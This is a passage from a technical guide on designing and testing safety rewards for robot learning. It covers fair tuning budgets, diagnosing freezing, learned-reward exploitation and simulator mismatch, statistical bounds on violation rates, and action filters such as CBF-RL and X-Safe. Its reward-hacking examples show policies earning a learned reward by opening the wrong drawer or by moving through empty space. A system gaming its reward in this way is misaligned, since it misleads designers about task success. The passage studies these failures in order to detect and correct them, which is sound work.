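The number of attempts matters most. Suppose safe success across weight settings is normally distributed, with a mean of 80% and a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The best of four settings will average about 85%, and the best of 24 about 90%. An automated search with 24 full training runs could therefore beat an expert who tried four settings, even if the search chose its settings at random.

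A simple remedy is to give the hand-written reward the same budget of runs. To match EvoNav's 24 full runs, for example, one would try 24 settings of the hand-written weights. Random search over these settings would be a good baseline because it needs almost no human time. If a learned reward can't beat this baseline, its benefit came from searching rather than learning.

Using the same reward for every algorithm can also be unfair. Booth and colleagues tested 5,196 rewards in their grid world and found almost no relation between their rankings at discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8 (a rank correlation of 0.07). One reward scored 232,055 with one learning algorithm and 107 with another. A hand-written reward tuned for one algorithm may fail with a second for reasons unrelated to its quality, so each algorithm needs its own tuning budget. Booth and colleagues recommend defining two rewards, one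 to measure true performance on the task and one that can be tuned to help the algorithm learn. Methods should be compared using only the first.

The competing methods should also have the same sensors, demonstrations and simulator, and the same test layouts, kept hidden from both the designer and the search. Human time should be counted separately, including time spent on labels, limits, prompts and simulator repairs. Repeating the comparison on a second task would show how much of that work has to be redone.

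## Testing for the failures that remain

A robot can still fail after tuning, and the same failure can have several causes. If a robot won't go near a chair, the penalty may be too large, or the penalty may be reasonable and the robot may have had too little practice. These problems need different fixes, so it's worth finding the cause before changing any reward weights.

| Symptom | Likely causes | Test that separates them | Repair |
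|---|---|---|---|
| Freezes or avoids all contact | The penalties outweigh the task for any policy, or only for a beginner | Steer the robot through a few careful attempts and compare their reward with standing still | If they score lower, cut the penalties. If they score higher, start training from good attempts or phase the penalties in |
| Collects the learned reward without doing the task | The learned reward scores the wrong behaviour well, or the simulator has a loophole | Sort recorded attempts by outcome, compare their average learned rewards, and check the replays for impossible movements | Correct the learned reward, or fix the simulator |
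| Causes harm in new places | The danger model misses the hazard, or its penalty is too small | Read the danger score for the last steps before the harm | If it is low, add examples of the hazard. If it is high, raise the weight |
| Safe on average but not in the worst cases | A few conditions cause most of the harm, or a few training runs do | Report results by condition and by training run | Set a limit for each condition, or make training more stable |
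| Safe in the simulator but not on the robot | The physics differ, or the sensing does | Send the same recorded commands to both | If the movements differ, correct the physics. If they match, check the sensors |

### When the robot freezes

The button-press task in *Trajectory First* gives a simulated arm this reward at each step:

r = 0.001 × touch + 2.5 × press − 0.2 × collision

The touch term rises towards 1 as the arm gets closer to the button, and press is how far the button has moved down. The collision term is tanh(F/20), where F is the largest force from hitting the box around the button. It rises from 0 towards 1 as F increases.

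If distances are in metres and forces in newtons, holding the button down by 1 cm earns 0.025 per step, and a 2.5 N bump against the box cancels that. With ten times the weight on collisions, a 0.25 N brush would cancel it. Domino's policies never touched the button after a sharp rise in this penalty (the paper doesn't give the amount).

Before policy training, the warm start uses an evolutionary algorithm to find high-reward movements that press the button in different ways. Each whole movement is a smooth curve with four control points. Policy training then takes half of each batch from the best quarter of these movements and half from new attempts. With the raised penalty, returns fell, but every policy still pressed the button.

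The warm start therefore fixed a problem with exploration. The reward already favoured pressing over staying away, but Domino didn't discover this through step-by-step exploration. The experiment measured returns from five seeds in simulation and didn't count collisions, so it isn't evidence that the presses were gentle.

More random exploration can make freezing worse. Even with the ordinary penalty, adding noise to the policy's parameters caused frequent collisions with the box, and the final policies tended not to press the button.

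In the room-crossing example with a penalty of 15, a skilled driver scores far higher than a robot that stands still, so the reward is usable and the novice's low return comes from a lack of skill. If careful attempts scored lower than standing still, more practice wouldn't help. The cause might be false alarms that add up along a safe route, or one term weighted too heavily, as when doubling the force weight made ContactRL over-cautious.

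### When the robot earns the learned reward some other way

*Trajectory First* also includes a simple case of a robot exploiting a learned reward. One of its baselines, DIAYN, rewards an arm for movements that a network can tell apart. In a cube-pushing task, the arm earned this reward by moving through empty space. Only one episode in the exploration data shown changed the cube's position.

There is little evidence from physical robots. The clearest comes from *CriticHack*, but it is only indirect evidence about combined rewards because the learned reward replaces the designed one. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained policies in simulation to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, rewarding them with the output of Robometer, a model that estimates the probability of success from observations of an attempt. They then tested the policies on a Franka arm, with 120 trials for each row.

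| Training | Opened the right drawer | Opened the wrong one instead |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Simulator's own record of task completion | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Robometer with a corrected view | 18.3% | 10.8% |

A designer who looked only at task success would have been pleased with the Robometer policy, although its wrong-drawer rate had nearly tripled.

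Testing the reward model's accuracy wouldn't have caught the problem either. In simulation, a random success had an 85% chance of scoring above a random failure, but most failures were attempts that made no progress, which are easy to recognise. That chance was only 54%, little better than guessing, when the failure was an attempt that opened the wrong drawer.

Luo and colleagues explain the result with a standard formula for training that keeps the new policy close to the old one:

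new share of an outcome ∝ old share × e^(score/β)

A larger β keeps the policy closer to where it started. Suppose that at first 20% of attempts succeed, 15% go to the wrong drawer and 65% achieve nothing, with scores of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2. With β = 0.5, the shares become about 42%, 17% and 41%. Wrong-drawer attempts become more common even though they score well below successes, because they mostly replace attempts that score even lower.

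This gives designers a test they can run before training. They record the starting policy's attempts, sort them by outcome and compare the average scores. If a harmful outcome scores higher than the attempts it could replace, training will probably make it more common. Luo and colleagues used this rule on a cube-stacking task to predict in which of three layouts the robot would learn to stack the wrong cube more often. The share of attempts that stacked the wrong cube rose from 20% to 69% in that layout and didn't rise in the other two.

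The fix redraws each recorded attempt with every object not named in the instruction returned to its original place, then scores the attempt again, so opening the wrong drawer no longer counts as progress. The method needs no human labels, but it needs a simulator that can redraw the scene.

Accuracy is still worth measuring. Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) found in *RoboReward* that, across three simulated tasks, a reward model's accuracy on unseen recordings had a correlation of 0.83 with the performance of the policies trained on it. But when Luo and colleagues trained the drawer policy on RoboReward's larger model, success rose by 5.9 percentage points and wrong-drawer failures rose by 11.6. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) reports that paraphrasing the instruction can change the learned reward for the same movement, so a designer should score each recording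 under several wordings.

*AI Finds A Way* (2026) separates flawed rewards from training environments with bugs or missing constraints. If an arm earns reward by waving in empty space, the reward needs to change. But correcting the reward won't help if the simulator lets the gripper pass through a solid drawer front, because that fault has to be fixed in the simulator.

### When the hazard is new

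A danger model can fail on a new hazard in two ways. If the danger score was low just before a collision, the model missed the hazard and needs more examples of it. If the score was high, the model flagged the hazard but the penalty was too small to change the robot's route. Raising the penalty's weight helps only in the second case. In the first, it would mostly make the robot more cautious around hazards the model already detects.

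To check for this, a designer should keep some hazards out of both training and tuning.

*ManiGuard* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides a good pattern for such tests. Its benchmark has 200 simulated household tasks in six families, such as taking an object out of a crowded area or putting a lid on a container and then moving it. Each task has written safety rules, for example that the robot must not move the container until the lid is on. A program checks the rules at every step but doesn't stop the attempt when one is broken, so it can record that the robot finished a task unsafely.

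Each task also comes in four altered versions, each changing one thing: the target's colour, the wording of the instruction, the positions of the objects or the room. The safety rules stay the same, so a designer can tell which change caused a drop in safe success.

Peng and colleagues tested vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. A new room or target colour hurt π0.5 most, while rewording the instruction removed nearly all of SmolVLA's safe successes. A test that changed only the furniture would have missed SmolVLA's sensitivity to wording.

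### When the average looks safe

Peng and colleagues then trained the models to imitate 8,000 demonstrations that completed the task without breaking a rule. Safe success rose from near zero to between 7.5% and 29.8%, depending on the model. The models didn't train on a reward, so this is evidence about demonstrations rather than combined rewards, but the results are still a good reason to report safe success.

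Before this training, 78–83% of the models' attempts counted as safe, but in half to four-fifths of those, the robot never touched a relevant object. Afterwards, 6–21% of successful attempts still broke a safety rule, depending on the model. Two models each completed about 32% of tasks, but their violation rates differed by six percentage points.

The overall violation rate is a product of two numbers:

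violation rate = share of attempts with contact × violation rate in those attempts

Training raised the share of trials in which π0.5 touched something from 41% to 84%, and cut the share of those in which it broke the rules from 54% to 21%. Its overall rate of rule-breaking fell from about 22% to 18%. SmolVLA also broke the rules less often once it touched something, but it touched things so much more often that its overall rate rose from 16.8% to 37.3%. A designer who looked only at the overall rate might conclude that training had made SmolVLA clumsier.

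Averages across tasks can also hide large differences between them. No model broke a rule on the crowded-area tasks, and the best reached 81.2% safe success. But every trained model stayed below 2% safe success on the cabinet tasks and the tasks that involve cleaning a dirty container. Increasing demonstrations from 8 to 40 per task didn't reliably help on the cabinet tasks.

An average limit on collisions has the same weakness. Suppose 95% of the room robot's crossings are easy and collision-free, and the other 5% pass a crowded corner where it collides one time in five. It averages one collision per hundred crossings, which satisfies a limit of 0.01 per crossing despite the high collision rate in the corner. A separate limit for crowded crossings would expose the problem and give the robot an incentive to fix it during training.

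### When the robot behaves differently from the simulator

Peng and colleagues ran three of the trained models on a real Franka arm, in scenes that roughly matched the simulated ones. They tested 12 settings, with 30 attempts at each in simulation and on the robot. The two sets of safe success rates were strongly correlated (r = 0.88), and the models ranked in the same order in all four matched conditions. But violation rates were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.09).

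Simulation was therefore useful for choosing a model but not for estimating how often the real robot would break a rule. Chance may explain part of the mismatch, since if the true violation rate is 20%, the rate measured over 30 attempts has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. In addition, a human operator judged the physical attempts instead of the checking program, which needs data from the simulator.

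To find the cause of a mismatch on another robot, a designer can send the same recorded commands to the simulator and the real robot. If the real robot moves differently, the simulated physics or motor control is wrong, and measuring properties such as joint friction may help. If the movements match but the policy chooses different commands when it is in control, the cameras or other sensors are the more likely cause.

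### A test procedure

These steps work for any combined reward:

1. **Log the designed return and the learned return separately, along with the cost.** Suppose a learned reward pays the room robot 0.7 for every step spent clear of furniture. A robot that stands in an open corner for 60 steps has a total return of 36, slightly more than for crossing the room. The separate logs give a learned return of 42 and a designed return of −6, the same as for a parked robot.
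2. **Retrain without the learned part.** Keep the training budget the same. If safe success doesn't change, the learned part isn't helping. If a fault disappears, the learned part probably caused it.
3. **Test the finished policy on held-out hazards.** Change one thing at a time, and don't adjust the reward between tests.
4. **Report safe success.** Include the number of attempts, the share in which the robot engaged with the task, and the result for the worst condition.

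### How much a small trial can prove

A perfect safety record means little if it is short. If the true chance of a violation is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this equal to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Attempts with no violations | 95% upper bound on the violation rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 25 | 11% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
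| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Five clean runs are therefore compatible with a robot that has an accident in nearly half its runs. For 30 or more clean runs, dividing 3 by the number of runs gives almost the same upper bound as the exact calculation. A single violation raises the number of runs needed for a 1% bound from about 300 to about 470.

The formula assumes independent attempts. ContactRL's 360 handovers without excessive force would give a bound of 0.8%, but only 12 people took part. If the risk depends mostly on how a person holds out a hand, the number of people matters more than the number of handovers, and as many as 22% of people could have a problem.

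Test results apply only to the conditions tested, however many trials are run. If a robot crosses a tidy room 300 times without failing, those trials put no bound on its failure rate in a room with a toddler.

### Why a reward gives no guarantee

A reward affects the robot only through training. Once the policy is running, the network produces an action in every state, including states unlike any in training. Nothing checks that action against the reward, so neither a penalty of 12 nor one of 1,200 can block an unsafe action at that point.

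Training in a simulator adds another source of error. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a world model exploitable if one policy does better than another in the model but worse in the real environment. It proves that this is essentially unavoidable when the set of possible policies is large. The simulator's ranking therefore can't be relied on alone, although the theorem doesn't imply that training will find a wrongly ranked policy.

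A safeguard applied directly to the robot's actions can stop a bad command before it reaches the motors. It relies on its own assumptions, but a designer can state and check them.

### CBF-RL: filtering actions during training

Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, use a control barrier function. This is a formula h that is positive in safe positions and negative in unsafe ones, such as the distance between the robot's edge and the nearest obstacle. The filter requires

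∇h · v ≥ −αh

where v is the robot's velocity, ∇h points in the direction that increases h fastest, and α sets how quickly the robot may use up its remaining distance.

With α = 2 per second, a robot may approach a chair at up to 1 m/s from 0.5 m away and up to 0.2 m/s from 0.1 m away. Suppose the robot is 0.5 m away and the policy commands 1.5 m/s towards the chair and 0.3 m/s sideways. The filter cuts the approach speed to 1 m/s and leaves the sideways speed unchanged, because it makes the smallest change that satisfies the rule.

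Yang and colleagues also add a hand-written penalty that depends on how far a command breaks the rule and how much the filter changes the command. For the command above, with their σ = 0.5, the penalty before weighting is 0.5 for breaking the rule plus 0.63 for the correction. The robot therefore learns to propose safe commands itself, without having to crash first.

They tested the parts separately in a simulation where a disc-shaped robot had to reach a goal among obstacles. Each success rate comes from 1,000 random layouts.

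| Used in training | Success with the filter still on | Success with the filter off |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Penalty only | Not tested | 91.9% |
| Neither | Not tested | 51.4% |

Training with only the filter gave the policy no incentive to propose safe commands, and it did badly without the filter. Most of the benefit that remains once the filter is off comes from the penalty. The policy trained with both succeeded 92.7% of the time and the one trained with the penalty alone 91.9%, which is too close to separate with 1,000 layouts. The filter's extra benefit was clearer when random disturbances affected the robot's motion, with success rates of 91.7% for both and 87.6% for the penalty alone.

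The proof covers a point that moves exactly at the commanded velocity. With α = 2 and a time step of 0.005 seconds, the point keeps at least 99% of the remaining distance at each step, apart from an error that shrinks with the time step. The designer must also supply a valid barrier function and know where the obstacles are.

None of this guarantees safe behaviour after the filter is switched off, and Yang and colleagues ran their physical robot, a Unitree G1 humanoid, without the filter. The robot steered around obstacles when an operator's command would have made it hit them, and it climbed 0.3 m steps on which a policy trained without the method stumbled. These demonstrations are impressive, but without trial counts they can't be used to bound the failure rate. The simulated results are a reason to leave the filter on if the robot's sensors and computer can support it.

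### X-Safe: masking actions at run time

*X-Safe* (Beaudin, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026) adds a safeguard to a robot arm's finished policy without retraining it. Before each movement, the safeguard samples joint positions in a nearby region and checks each for collisions in a virtual copy of the scene. It removes the parts of the region where it finds collisions, then samples again, until the rest passes a statistical test.

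The program then scales the policy's action down to fit the safe region, a method called action masking. Suppose the arm can move up to 0.015 in some direction but the safe region extends only 0.006. The program multiplies the action by 0.006/0.015, or 0.4, so a proposed movement of 0.010 becomes 0.004. Even a movement of 0.005, which was already inside the region, becomes 0.002, so the arm slows down near obstacles. If the region doesn't pass the test within 12 rounds, the arm moves towards the region's centre instead.

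The stated guarantee is that, with at least 99.5% probability, no more than 2% of the region's volume is in collision. For a sequence of ten actions, the probability falls to 95%. However, the published settings may not meet the theorem's condition. If the logarithm in that condition is natural, the theorem requires about 2,120 samples per round, but the paper lists 1,024, which would support a limit of about 4%.

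The guarantee also covers the region as a whole, not the action that the policy chooses. A policy that repeatedly chose actions in the unsafe 2% would collide far more often than the limit. Beaudin and colleagues acknowledge that they assume the policy chooses evenly across the region, and report that collisions in their tests were rarer than the limit.

In 200 simulated attempts to pick up a can from a cluttered bin, the policy without a safeguard succeeded 73.3% of the time and was in collision during 31.3% of time steps. With X-Safe, success fell to 66.4% and collisions fell to 0.04% of time steps (the paper's text gives 0.02%). With RAIL, an earlier safeguard, the policy succeeded 53.2% of the time and was in collision during 0.8% of time steps.

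The physical test used an obstacle that was absent from the policy's training. An xArm7 had to move an object into a bin, with 25 runs in each condition. Without the X-Safe safeguard, the arm completed 52% of runs but collided in every one. With it, the arm completed 44% and had no collisions, which raised safe success from 0% to 44%. The average time for a successful run also rose, from 54 to 97 seconds. By the earlier formula, 25 runs without a collision give an upper bound of 11% on the collision rate.

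The remaining failures were a new kind of freezing. Near the obstacle, the policy pushed the arm one way and the safeguard pushed it back, so the arm looped. Beaudin and colleagues suggest training or fine-tuning the policy with the safeguard in place, which would let it learn a route the safeguard permits.

X-Safe also depends on its virtual scene. It assumes that obstacles stay still or change only occasionally, and it checks for collisions, not spills or excessive force. It can protect the arm from an obstacle that is new to the policy, but only if the cameras detect it and locate it correctly. In 20 more runs, Beaudin and colleagues estimated the obstacle's position from a camera and enlarged its virtual copy by 2 mm to allow for error, and the arm again had no collisions.
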